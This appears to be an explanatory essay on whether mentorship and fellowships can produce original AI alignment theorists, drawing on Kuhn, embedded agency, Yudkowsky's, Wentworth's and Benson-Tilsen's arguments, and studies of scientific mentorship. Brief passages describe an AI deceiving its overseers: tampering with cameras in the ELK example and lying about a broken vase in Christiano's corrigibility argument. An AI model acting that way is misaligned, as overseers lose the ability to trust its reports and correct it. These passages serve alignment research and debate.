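# Can training programs produce original theorists of AI alignment?

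## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including future systems that may be far more capable than people. Much of the field does prosaic alignment, which means working on AI built with current machine-learning methods and testing ideas on existing models. A smaller group thinks the field still lacks the basic concepts it would need to align very capable systems, and that somebody has to invent them. Members of this group disagree about where the inventors will come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks nobody knows how to teach the ability to invent such concepts, while people who run training programs think mentorship, peers and time can develop it.

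In this dispute, an original theorist is someone who starts a theoretical research direction that others can build on, rather than extending someone else's. The work of a historian of science helps explain why a field might need such people and why it might struggle to train them.

### A field before its first paradigm

Researchers who think alignment lacks its basic concepts often call it preparadigmatic. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), which uses "paradigm" for a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and which leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was such an achievement. Before it, no view of light was generally accepted. One school took light to be particles coming off objects, another took it to be a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third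 explained it partly by something the eye gives off. Writers had no shared beliefs to start from, so each "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and wrote as much against the other schools as about light.

The study of electricity followed the same pattern in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group started from attraction and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and some of its members had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win the next generation of electricians over to his theory, although the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.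 After that, electricians could stop arguing about fundamentals and do more precise and specialised work.

Kuhn's account bears on training because students of a mature science learn mainly by studying its paradigms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an accepted model solution supplies new puzzles, approaches to solving them, and a standard for judging proposed solutions. A student in a preparadigmatic field has no version of these that everyone accepts, and can either join a school of thought and learn its habits or try to start another.

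The line between preparadigmatic and mature fields is less sharp than the word "preparadigmatic" suggests. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that the early schools have something like paradigms of their own. He now thought that a maturing field acquires a different kind of paradigm, one good enough to identify puzzles, give clues to their solution and guarantee that a really clever practitioner will succeed. So even a preparadigmatic field may have things to teach, though it cannot offer that guarantee.

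Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, calls alignment pre-paradigmatic in its short definition of the term, *Pre-paradigmatic*. By this it means that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. According to Dovetail, they largely agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems that a paradigm would have to cover.

Some alignment researchers think Kuhn's framework is overused. Kuhn argued from historical case studies, and these critics want someone to define his stages precisely and test them on more recent science before relying on them. They also point out that alignment researchers are trying to build something, an AI that is good for humanity, so they agree about ends far more than early physicists did and are confused mostly about means. The critics therefore consider the Apollo program a better precedent than optics before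 Newton. They also expect theories of agents to look more like biology than physics, with much of the work coming after people understand the broad picture. A narrower complaint is that people who use Kuhn's terms misread him, because he held that a school wins by solving a problem its rivals also consider important, which explaining its outlook at length cannot replace.

This quarrel about a word reflects a practical disagreement about how much alignment depends on new theory. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If he is right, a shortage of original theorists matters much less. Others doubt that experiments on existing models will be enough. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on the launch of Sequent,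 a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory. Its founders think the AI labs' empirical programs are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before its developers train it. Such doubts are a reason to want more theory, but they don't show that more theory would provide that confidence.

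### One problem from agent foundations

The dispute is often about agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. This research is meant as groundwork for aligning very capable AI, and its researchers think some of the concepts they need are missing. It is part of conceptual alignment research, which covers any alignment work done mainly through argument, definition and mathematics.

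*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces two characters. One, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. The standard ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is exactly defined, although no computer could run it.

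Emmy, on the other hand, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, which would have to include a complete model of herself. Her choice is also a fact about the world she is reasoning about. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the ones she won't take.

This last difficulty appears when one tries to define the agent formally. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, cares only about money, and knows itself well enough to know that it will take the five. A common way to evaluate the alternative is to ask how likely each result is, given that the agent takes the ten. The formula for this conditional probability is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where A is taking the ten and B is the result. Since the agent knows that P(A) is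 zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that uses logical proof instead of probability can do worse than that. Demski and Garrabrant describe one with a simple program that searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to find no such proof, since the ten is worth more.

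Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because the agent does not take the ten and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". So the agent, given a long enough search, finds a proof of P and takes the five dollars. More thinking would not change its choice, because that choice keeps P true.

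Each step in that reasoning is logically valid. The problem is that nobody has given a satisfactory meaning to "if I took the ten" when the agent can prove that it won't.

Researchers have made a little progress on other parts of the problem. If two agents try to predict each other by simulating each other, the simulations never end. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult it, and answers at random wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can reason about one another without the infinite loop, though they still need unlimited computing power. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues used the device in a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.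 In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When two identical copies of such an agent play this game, cooperation becomes rational because each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

Much simpler questions stayed open for a surprisingly long time. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), nobody seemed to have analysed in detail the most direct way of turning AIXI into an agent inside its world. Researchers usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

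### Deconfusion, and how anyone can tell it has happened

MIRI calls progress on such puzzles deconfusion, which means turning a vague puzzle into concepts clear enough to reason about. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2018, described it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty, he could think about infinity clearly without needing to be as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, because he had learned concepts that Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked hard to produce.

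Soares concludes that deconfusion can pass from one person to another. He gives the example of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell, who read them and expressed their content in a few equations that any physicist could learn. But in these stories, people pass on finished concepts. A course on infinite sets teaches students Cantor's results without giving them his ability to originate such ideas. The training dispute is about whether that ability can be passed on.

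Judging the work is also hard. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes days spent reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to state and prove theorems. Altair has never felt the need for an experiment, and says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. A commenter on the essay objects that without experiments nobody can know whether the mathematics describes anything real, and that people remember the elegant theories that worked and forget the many that did not. Another replies by citing Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments, all of which began with somebody thinking. Either way, newcomers to this work get little correction from experimental results. For a long time, they can judge whether an idea is any good only by what a few experienced people think of it.

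There are few original theorists of AI alignment. A five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 was planned for about 35 attendees, according to Iliad's call for applications, *Announcing*.

### Understanding, contribution and origination

Arguments about training programs often run together three different results.

**Understanding** means grasping the problem well enough to explain, for example, why the agent above takes the five dollars and why the obvious repairs do not work.

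**Contribution** means adding something of value to a research direction that another person began, such as a proof, a counterexample or a better definition.

**Origination** means starting a direction that others build on. Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency qualifies because Meulemans and colleagues, a mostly Google team that includes Hutter, built on both the concept and the reflective oracles that came out of the same line of research. The Google team's own framework is at least a contribution. It will count as origination if other people work within it, which nobody could have known when it appeared.

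The dispute is about whether training programs can produce people who originate theories of AI alignment. A fellow's good paper on a mentor's agenda is evidence that a program can produce people who contribute to existing research. The complaint that newcomers never see the hard part of the problem is about how well they understand it. Either may be relevant to whether programs can produce original theorists, but neither settles the question, and a person can be strong at contributing, understanding or originating and weak at another of the three.

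Origination is also a lower bar than it may sound. An original theorist need not found an entire field's paradigm, as Newton did for optics, or work alone. Franklin built on the work of the fluid theorists and used the Leyden jar, which others had invented. Kuhn added in his postscript that even a revolution, in his sense, may occur in a community of fewer than twenty-five people, which is fewer than attended the Carnegie Mellon conference.

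### The programs and the parties

Four kinds of program recur in the debate. In a short workshop, participants spend a few days or weeks learning a body of ideas and trying out problems together. A mentored fellowship pairs each participant with an established researcher for some months, usually to work on a topic within the mentor's research direction. An incubator asks participants to come up with their own research directions, and gives them money, time and frequent criticism while they do. In a peer-taught seminar, participants prepare the material and teach it to one another.

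The main doubters are Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. The organisers of MATS, a large fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with senior mentors in AI safety, are prominent among those who think that programs can develop research talent. Smaller programs have aimed more directly at new theoretical directions. MIRI has looked for theorists to hire, and its researchers have also tried to train them.

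## The case that the ability cannot yet be taught

Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who worked at MIRI, have made this case most fully. Yudkowsky bases his argument on his failure to pass on an ability he thinks he has. Wentworth bases his on how much technical knowledge newcomers lack, and Benson-Tilsen bases his on about a decade of work on the problem. None of them says the ability can never be taught, and their reasons differ enough that one could be right and the others wrong.

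### Noticing a difficulty unprompted

Yudkowsky's version is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work. In his example from machine learning, most neural networks used to rely on the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. The ReLU works much better and is just max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A student can learn it in a minute, but the field took decades to find it. Yudkowsky thinks the ability to find such ideas is scarce, much as with Cantor and infinity.

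Scientists usually acquire judgment by being wrong. A young researcher has a brilliant theory, ignores older colleagues' warnings, watches the theory fail, and eventually gives similar warnings to younger researchers. Yudkowsky thinks alignment cannot rely on this process, because the first major failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers would have to foresee the failure without an authority to tell them where to look. He thinks a scientific education leaves most people unprepared for that.

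He says he worked out the difficulties on his list without anyone arguing him into them, and he has trouble feeling hopeful about people who waited for somebody else's persuasive argument. He calls the ability to notice such difficulties unprompted "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me" and does not know how to train it into others. He can only guess at its components, which may include what he calls security mindset (roughly, the habit of assuming that a system is unsafe until one understands why it would be safe), a refusal to play out familiar scripts, and an ability to work in a field that is in chaos.

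For the same reason, he thinks reading the list cannot turn someone into a core alignment researcher. He says a peer of its author could write it from scratch. He also says that some of the analysis must be mistaken, and that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. He had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, yet nobody else wrote such a document in the roughly five years he was busy with other things. He allows for one hopeful explanation, that somebody else knew all of it but couldn't write clearly.

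He also does not think that paying five million dollars each to proven geniuses from other fields would buy great alignment work. Many of them proved themselves in fields where results come quickly and are easy to judge, and they may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others could recognise their talent, which may not be where humanity most needed it. The ability he has in mind is rare, so most of them probably lack it. He thinks funders could not tell good work from bad without him there to judge it.

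Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance of making core contributions than somebody picked at random. But he would have a little more hope if funders kept advance payments to people who look likely to do good work separate from a credible promise of large rewards once it is done.

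Near the end of the list, he also describes a world that survives, in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. This is hard to reconcile with an ability that only one living person has shown. Either a fair number of young physicists already have the ability, or enough years on the problem would bring it out in some of them. In the first case, a program could help by finding them, and in the second, by supporting them while they learn.

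The argument also generalizes quickly from one teacher to teaching in general. "I do not know how to train it" describes only Yudkowsky's own knowledge. Somebody else could know how, or people could learn it through practice that nobody can fully explain. His failure to replace himself is evidence, since he presumably understood the ability better than most and had strong reasons to pass it on, but it is weaker evidence than the failure of a field with hundreds of teachers would be. Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist who then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's view of the alignment problem in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano writes that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard rests largely on his own attempts, while society has put very little effort into it. He adds that MIRI would probably fail at most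 of the problems that established fields solve routinely, so its failures are little evidence of how hard a problem is. The same caution applies to its failures at teaching.

### Whether writing the list is a fair test

Christiano also rejects the idea that people who have not written such a list are unlikely to contribute. He thinks the document is mainly rhetoric or teaching, which others had no particular reason to prioritise. In his view, its choice of important ideas reflects Yudkowsky's own intellectual interests, and other people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties.

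Christiano's example is ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Suppose an AI guards a building and its developers train it on what the cameras show. If the AI can tamper with the cameras, it can make the building look perfectly safe, perhaps in ways no human reviewer would recognise. Training it on human judgments does not obviously help, because it may learn to predict what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. Christiano counts at least ten difficulties in the report that he thinks are as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he considers the other half, if anything, more important.

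If Christiano is right, other people had noticed fatal difficulties before Yudkowsky wrote his list, but had written them up in another form. Christiano made the count himself, though, and he ran the organisation that wrote the report.

Yudkowsky put the question to a rough test. Readers had said that many people could have written his list, so in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) he invited them to write better principles of corrigibility than the ones he was about to publish. Corrigibility here means the properties that would stop an AI from wanting to kill its makers when they had not built it exactly right. Yudkowsky had written about 2,200 words of principles in an afternoon, as part of an online novel. He doubted the value of the exercise from the start, and admitted that he could not pass many tests that other people might build around things they found easy.

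One reader produced fifteen principles in about 40 minutes, including penalties for acquiring resources and heavy penalties for touching tripwires. Another reader called this the best list so far. A third objected that one of the principles, giving the AI a final goal of not existing, might lead it to destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild the AI. Someone else spent one to two hours on a longer list focused on keeping the AI's reasoning and effects within a small region of space and time.

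Christiano declined to write a list and offered an argument instead. In his example, an AI breaks a vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, quietly sweep up the pieces, make a feeble attempt to hide them, or buy an identical vase and lie about it successfully. The owner scores each of the first three worse than the one before, but gives the last the best score of all because nothing seems wrong. The behaviours that score well therefore form two groups, honest ones and successful deceptions, with failed deceptions between them. Christiano thought this gap was the main useful idea about corrigibility, and more useful than a list of properties. He expected any verdict on the exercise to come down to taste, and said the same of the list of lethalities.

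The exercise could not have done much to confirm or refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what people notice without being prompted, because the invitation was itself a prompt. It did show that several people could produce relevant ideas quickly, and that they had no agreed way to rank those ideas. A training program would have the same difficulty judging which of its participants were good theorists.

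### Years of technical study

Wentworth (2024) is more specific about what newcomers lack. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most of the field works on easy problems, partly because funders and colleagues reward visible progress. He uses Carol, an imaginary researcher working on ELK, to show how he thinks a newcomer's mind works. Carol sees that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable, which would stop anyone from correcting it. She briefly wonders whether one could manage without trusting the sensors at all, which Wentworth considers her first thought about the real problem. Within seconds she has found nowhere to start, so she turns back to something easier and justifies the choice later. Arguing her out of the justification would not help, because she would find another.

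He thinks that people who could see a way into the problem would not turn away from it, and in his experience physicists often do see one. He puts the knowledge and intelligence required at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc". He has only an undergraduate degree himself, but has studied enough on his own that somebody compared his reading list to a home-made doctorate. He does not think a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, gives comparable general skill. He had tried "to some extent" to train people who lacked the background and came to think that nothing replaces years of technical study.

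Some readers took this as a claim about raw intelligence. Wentworth replied that intelligence is necessary, but that he had chosen physics postdocs mostly for how much applied mathematics they know. He said that people usually get started on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something in another subject and borrowing the tools that work there, so a person who knows more subjects can find more resemblances. He thought that self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge, and that lack of motivation is the main reason people fail at it. He also thought they could practise on interesting unsolved problems, preferably outside AI.

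Wentworth's argument is about how long training takes. By the time someone is a physics postdoc, universities have trained them for many years through courses, supervision and research. If Wentworth is right, a program lasting weeks or months can admit people who already have the necessary background, but it cannot supply that background. His argument therefore counts against most existing programs as a way of making theorists out of people with ordinary technical degrees. It leaves open whether a program lasting several years would work.

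Wentworth's evidence for the threshold is thin. He points to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, where most of the people he had in mind seemed in no danger of turning away from the hard problems. But people who travel to a theory conference have already chosen to work on theory, so they would probably differ from the average newcomer whatever they had studied. He gives no numbers for the people he tried to train, or for the physicists who made no progress. He also judges who has made progress himself, and leading theorists in the field give different lists of the hard problems. One later reviewer of the essay took most of it as a complaint that other researchers' taste differs from Wentworth's, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the account of turning away insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by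 following their curiosity, if their research taste was good enough.

One commenter agreed that the right people are rare but disputed the reason, arguing that work in a preparadigmatic field depends less on a physicist's kind of ability than on unusual habits of thought. On this view, researchers have to keep track for themselves of what makes sense, invent new concepts, connect small details to the overall structure of a problem, and believe that more is possible than others have achieved. Above all, they have to stay confused for a long time. Einstein took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it, and by the commenter's account he nearly gave up the week before he finished. The commenter concluded that putting physics postdocs from good universities in a room together would achieve little.

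This objection makes the case for training harder to defend in one respect, because there are textbooks on applied mathematics but no established course in tolerating ten years of confusion. The commenter thought that strong selection effects determine who ends up doing such work, and that Yudkowsky's essays on rationality had been one of the more effective ways of recruiting people to alignment. Another participant was suspicious of the theory because he wanted it to be true. He had not seen promising work in this direction from anyone who was not also visibly very clever. Stories about Einstein and Darwin leave out the people who were obsessed with the wrong thing, and he did not know whether deliberately cultivating obsession would help.

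The same discussion produced at least one suggestion for training the less tangible part. A reader pointed out that textbook exercises feel as though somebody meant them to be solved, so a person can be very good at them and poor at new problems. Another said that he learned mainly by trying to write the textbook himself, on information theory for example, and consulted existing ones only when badly stuck. This gives the learner problems that are new to him but easier than those at the research frontier. He admitted that the method is slow, and somebody replied that it is hopeless in mathematics, where one chapter may contain several people's life's work. Nobody offered results for the method beyond that reader's own experience.

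### Understanding that nobody can hand over

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, begins by telling people who want to work on the hardest part of alignment that he doesn't especially think they should. He thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important, and that human intelligence amplification is a better investment than alignment research. As credentials, he says that he tried to solve the problem for about a decade and mentored a number of people "with unknown success". He wrote the advice in a day and warns that it comes without caveats or evidence.

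His main claim is that a newcomer cannot get the necessary understanding from other people: "You cannot read the understanding that you need." He suggests reading Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing, including *AGI Ruin*, and then little else. The field has neither solved its problems nor stated them properly, so no list of the right questions exists.

Deference makes this worse. Newcomers have already accepted other people's answers to many important questions, often without realising it. Benson-Tilsen considers this normal and even necessary, but thinks it will probably prevent them from contributing much. Some go for years without questioning an assumption that determines what they work on, and by then they have built a career on it. He also warns against questioning assumptions lazily, because a person who interrupts to ask "alignment to what?" has often picked the easiest assumption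 to question and is avoiding the lesson that someone more experienced is trying to teach.

He recommends a good deal of practice instead. He most stresses a game called Builder/Breaker, in which one person proposes a way to make a safe AGI and then the same person or someone else tries to show why it must fail. He tells beginners to play it perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and to start with complete proposals. He says that people who work only on components will not learn about shell games, where a difficulty seems to disappear because the designer has moved it to a part that nobody is looking at. After each failure, the player should draw a broad conclusion, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack that too. He also suggests that learners ask how they could have reached the same thought faster.

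He also suggests that mentors give very motivated students firm guidance at the most abstract level possible, so that the students have room to find new ways of thinking. He compares this to a climbing coach, who should suggest trying a wider variety of methods instead of telling a climber where to put a foot. Mentors should also ask what general rule a student will take from a piece of advice. If a mentor tells a student to trust a particular expert on a key question, the student learns to settle key questions by trusting experts, which is the habit the mentor was supposed to break.

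Benson-Tilsen wrote instructions for mentoring, so he presumably thinks it can help. He claims that understanding cannot be read or handed over, but a student could still benefit from a coach, just as a climber who has to do all the climbing can. His argument counts most against programs in which a student spends a few months on a problem the mentor chose, using the mentor's assumptions. The student may produce a useful paper and finish more deferential than before. Benson-Tilsen cannot say from his own record whether abstract coaching avoids this, because he does not know how well his mentoring worked.

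In the discussion below the essay, he said he had suggested to about ten people that they take a job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment entirely from scratch, write about it, and increase the time if they made progress. He did not know whether this had worked for anyone. He said it may have worked for him and another researcher who ended up at MIRI, but in at least some such cases the job had nothing to do with AI. He suspected, though he admitted this was speculation, that people who take safety jobs tend to adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or spare attention for independent work.

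He also mentioned the more expensive idea of paying newcomers to investigate the problem afresh for one to four years, which he called the obvious guess at how to test whether someone can contribute. One reader had pointed out that potential in this kind of work is hard to see, perhaps even for the person who has it, so people may only be able to prove themselves through years of more conventional research. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a serious problem and said he did not know what to do about it.

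### What each of them would do instead

Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen are both pessimistic, but they disagree sharply about how researchers should approach the problem. Wentworth wants people who can borrow mathematical tools from other subjects. Benson-Tilsen thinks that anyone who talks only about neat mathematical or empirical things will miss the problem, because minds are large, tangled and strange, and researchers have to think about them directly. He compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most agent foundations work is like mathematicians playing with ideas that will eventually lead to calculus, which would be very useful for a moon flight but would take far too long. If Benson-Tilsen is right, Wentworth's physicists could make steady progress on the wrong problem.

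They would also spend money differently. Wentworth would recruit people at the level of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to stay with the hard problems. Yudkowsky's warning about geniuses from other fields applies to this plan, at least for recruits whose reputations come from work with quick feedback. Wentworth could answer that he is hiring people for the tools they bring, not their fame. Neither has compared physicists who moved into alignment with similar people from other backgrounds, which might help settle the disagreement.

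Yudkowsky has since moved closer to Benson-Tilsen's preferred solution. In 2025 he and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's companion website, describes alignment as far beyond what today's researchers can solve on the first critical try. It suggests that smarter humans might have a chance, since people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be able to recognise their own blind spots, avoid systematic biases and develop a theory of intelligence that works the first time. Another page, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, presents enhancement as the most promising of several routes that do not rely on AI. It argues that enhanced people would still have ordinary human brains and emotions, so others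 could understand their motives much better than those of an AI.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote about an ability that he had and could not pass on. The website instead describes a level of ability that apparently no living researcher has, in which case no training program could supply it. Both arguments can be true, but they set different standards. A person could start a theoretical direction that others build on without being able to align a superintelligence at the first attempt. *Embedded Agency* started such a direction, though nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. Much of the pessimism about teaching concerns solving the whole problem, so it applies less to producing original theorists.

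Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test to argue for amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one for avoiding it. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. Even if this is right, it does not show how amplification compares with teaching, which costs far less to try and could start now. The plan also depends on greater intelligence bringing the independence and patience that Wentworth's critics consider the scarce part. Yudkowsky himself has doubted that there will be time for genetic engineering to produce such people.

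One commenter on this plan asked why the field should give up on teaching so soon. A bachelor's degree commonly takes three or four years and a master's another two, and as far as the commenter knew, nobody had tried a program of comparable length and intensity for alignment theorists. Wentworth's years of study and Benson-Tilsen's one to four years of paid investigation both suggest trying a program on that scale. Most fellowships last a few months, so even if they have produced few original theorists, that is little evidence of what several years of training could do.

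## The case that mentorship and cohorts can develop theorists

The case for training programs depends on people being able to acquire skills that nobody can write down, not on anyone having a course that turns students into original theorists. Defenders think newcomers acquire these skills when they work beside an expert, argue with well-informed critics, practise deliberately on hard problems, and have enough time to stay with a question. Some evidence supports each of these conditions, although the best comes from older sciences.

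### Working beside an expert

Yudkowsky once made a good case for apprenticeship himself. In *Teaching the Unteachable*, written long before *AGI Ruin*, he cites a count that found 155 of 503 Nobel laureates had been students of other laureates. He allows that laureates may pick the best students and have political influence, but he still thinks the figure suggests that students learn things no laureate has managed to put in a book, through close supervision, free discussion and constant correction. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge.

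Yudkowsky tried to teach an apprentice, Marcello, to sense which problems in AI led somewhere. Marcello had competed in mathematics at the national level and was much faster at proofs than Yudkowsky, but people in competitions are told which problems matter. Sometimes Yudkowsky had him drop a proof because the important insight still seemed to be missing, and restate the problem from another angle. "You can pedal as well as I can," Yudkowsky told him, "but I'm still doing ninety percent of the steering." Yudkowsky struggled to explain his reasons, so the two worked on problem after problem in the hope that Marcello would learn to steer, though Yudkowsky does not say whether he did.

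Yudkowsky also expected more skills to become teachable over time. Before probability theory, an experienced gambler might have sensed that some throws of the dice were likelier than others, but could teach this only by watching over an apprentice's bets. Now anyone can learn to calculate the odds from a book. He hoped that other skills would go the same way, from unteachable to "apprenticeable" to publishable. This is consistent with his later statement that he does not know how to train people to notice fatal difficulties, but in the earlier essay he treated being unable to explain a skill as a reason to take on an apprentice.

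The best-known evidence about apprenticeship in science comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who found that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked as students or assistants of professors who also won the prize. The figure is hard to interpret because her interviews suggest that mentors and students selected each other. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of these laureates had chosen their mentors carefully and later chose their own students just as carefully. Student and mentor had usually found each other before either won a prize. Zuckerman called this "bilateral associative selection" (Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, *Social stratification in science*). If promising students and promising teachers seek each other out, prizewinners will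 tend to have prizewinning teachers even if the mentorship has no effect.

Larger genealogies have the same weakness. Chariker and colleagues traced doctoral lineages among 57,831 scientists, 402 of them laureates, and found that laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, descendants and close relations than other scientists did. They tested whether chance could explain this by randomly reassigning the prizes within the same network a thousand times, but that test doesn't rule out selection. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* reports that 702 of 736 laureates belong to a single connected academic family. This is weaker evidence still, because most other scientists may belong to such a family too. In Chariker and colleagues' data, the largest one contained 85 percent of the laureates and 71 percent of all the scientists.

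*Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids the problem of selection by using the Nazi government's dismissal of professors. In 1933 and 1934, about 18 percent of the mathematics professors at German universities, most of them Jewish, lost their posts. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated and could hardly go on supervising, so their students lost them for reasons unrelated to the students' talent. Even the students who took their doctorates in 1938 had entered university in 1930 on average, too early to have chosen a department with the dismissals in mind.

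Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to papers from 1925 to 1932 and averaged the scores within each department. He then followed everyone who took a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. In simplified form, he estimated

outcome = β × (faculty quality) + γ × (students per professor) + department effect + year effect + student's characteristics

The department effect accounts for any lasting advantage of a place like Göttingen, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected every department. So β measures how students' results changed when the quality of their own department changed, and he used only the changes caused by the dismissals. Some departments lost below-average professors, so their average quality rose as they shrank, which helps separate the effect of teacher quality from the disruption of losing teachers.

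When faculty quality was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between departments), students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. They also received 6.3 more citations over their careers, compared with an average of about 11. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study professors and found that the quality of their department did not affect their productivity. Young researchers therefore seem to gain much more from a strong department than established researchers do.

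These results are the best reason to think that experts pass something on to students beyond what selection explains, but they don't show that it is originality. A full professor may spend a career extending other people's work, and some of the benefit probably came from contacts and recommendations. The students also had about four years of courses and three years of dissertation work in which to learn from the experts. And German mathematics had recognised leaders, such as David Hilbert and Emmy Noether, while alignment theory has few experienced people and little agreement about which of them are good.

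Another worry is that an apprentice will just learn to do more of what the master does, but the evidence on this is mildly encouraging. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* describes research in which protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as others to win prizes or reach similar distinction. According to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, the most successful mentees study different topics from their mentors. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) found in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* that, among 18,856 biomedical researchers, those who combined the ideas of their graduate and postdoctoral mentors tended to do better.

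Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, found a similar pattern among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby fields. Students with several supervisors did better. When the supervisors' expertise was very different, students were more likely to train many doctoral students of their own later, but also more likely to train none. That risk might be reasonable for a program that wants a few original theorists, but perhaps not for one that wants many reliable contributors. However, adventurous students may seek out mentors with different expertise, so all of these correlations could reflect which students chose which mentors rather than the effect of the mentoring, which is the problem Waldinger's method was meant to solve.

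### Arguing with informed people

MATS gives less weight to any single mentor. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety, and yams, Jones and colleagues wrote up the results, describing researchers by type. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who works in fast feedback loops. A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who uses original theoretical ideas to decide which experiments are worth running. Christiano is one of their examples. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments themselves, which distinguishes them from agent foundations theorists, so what helps one group may not help the other.

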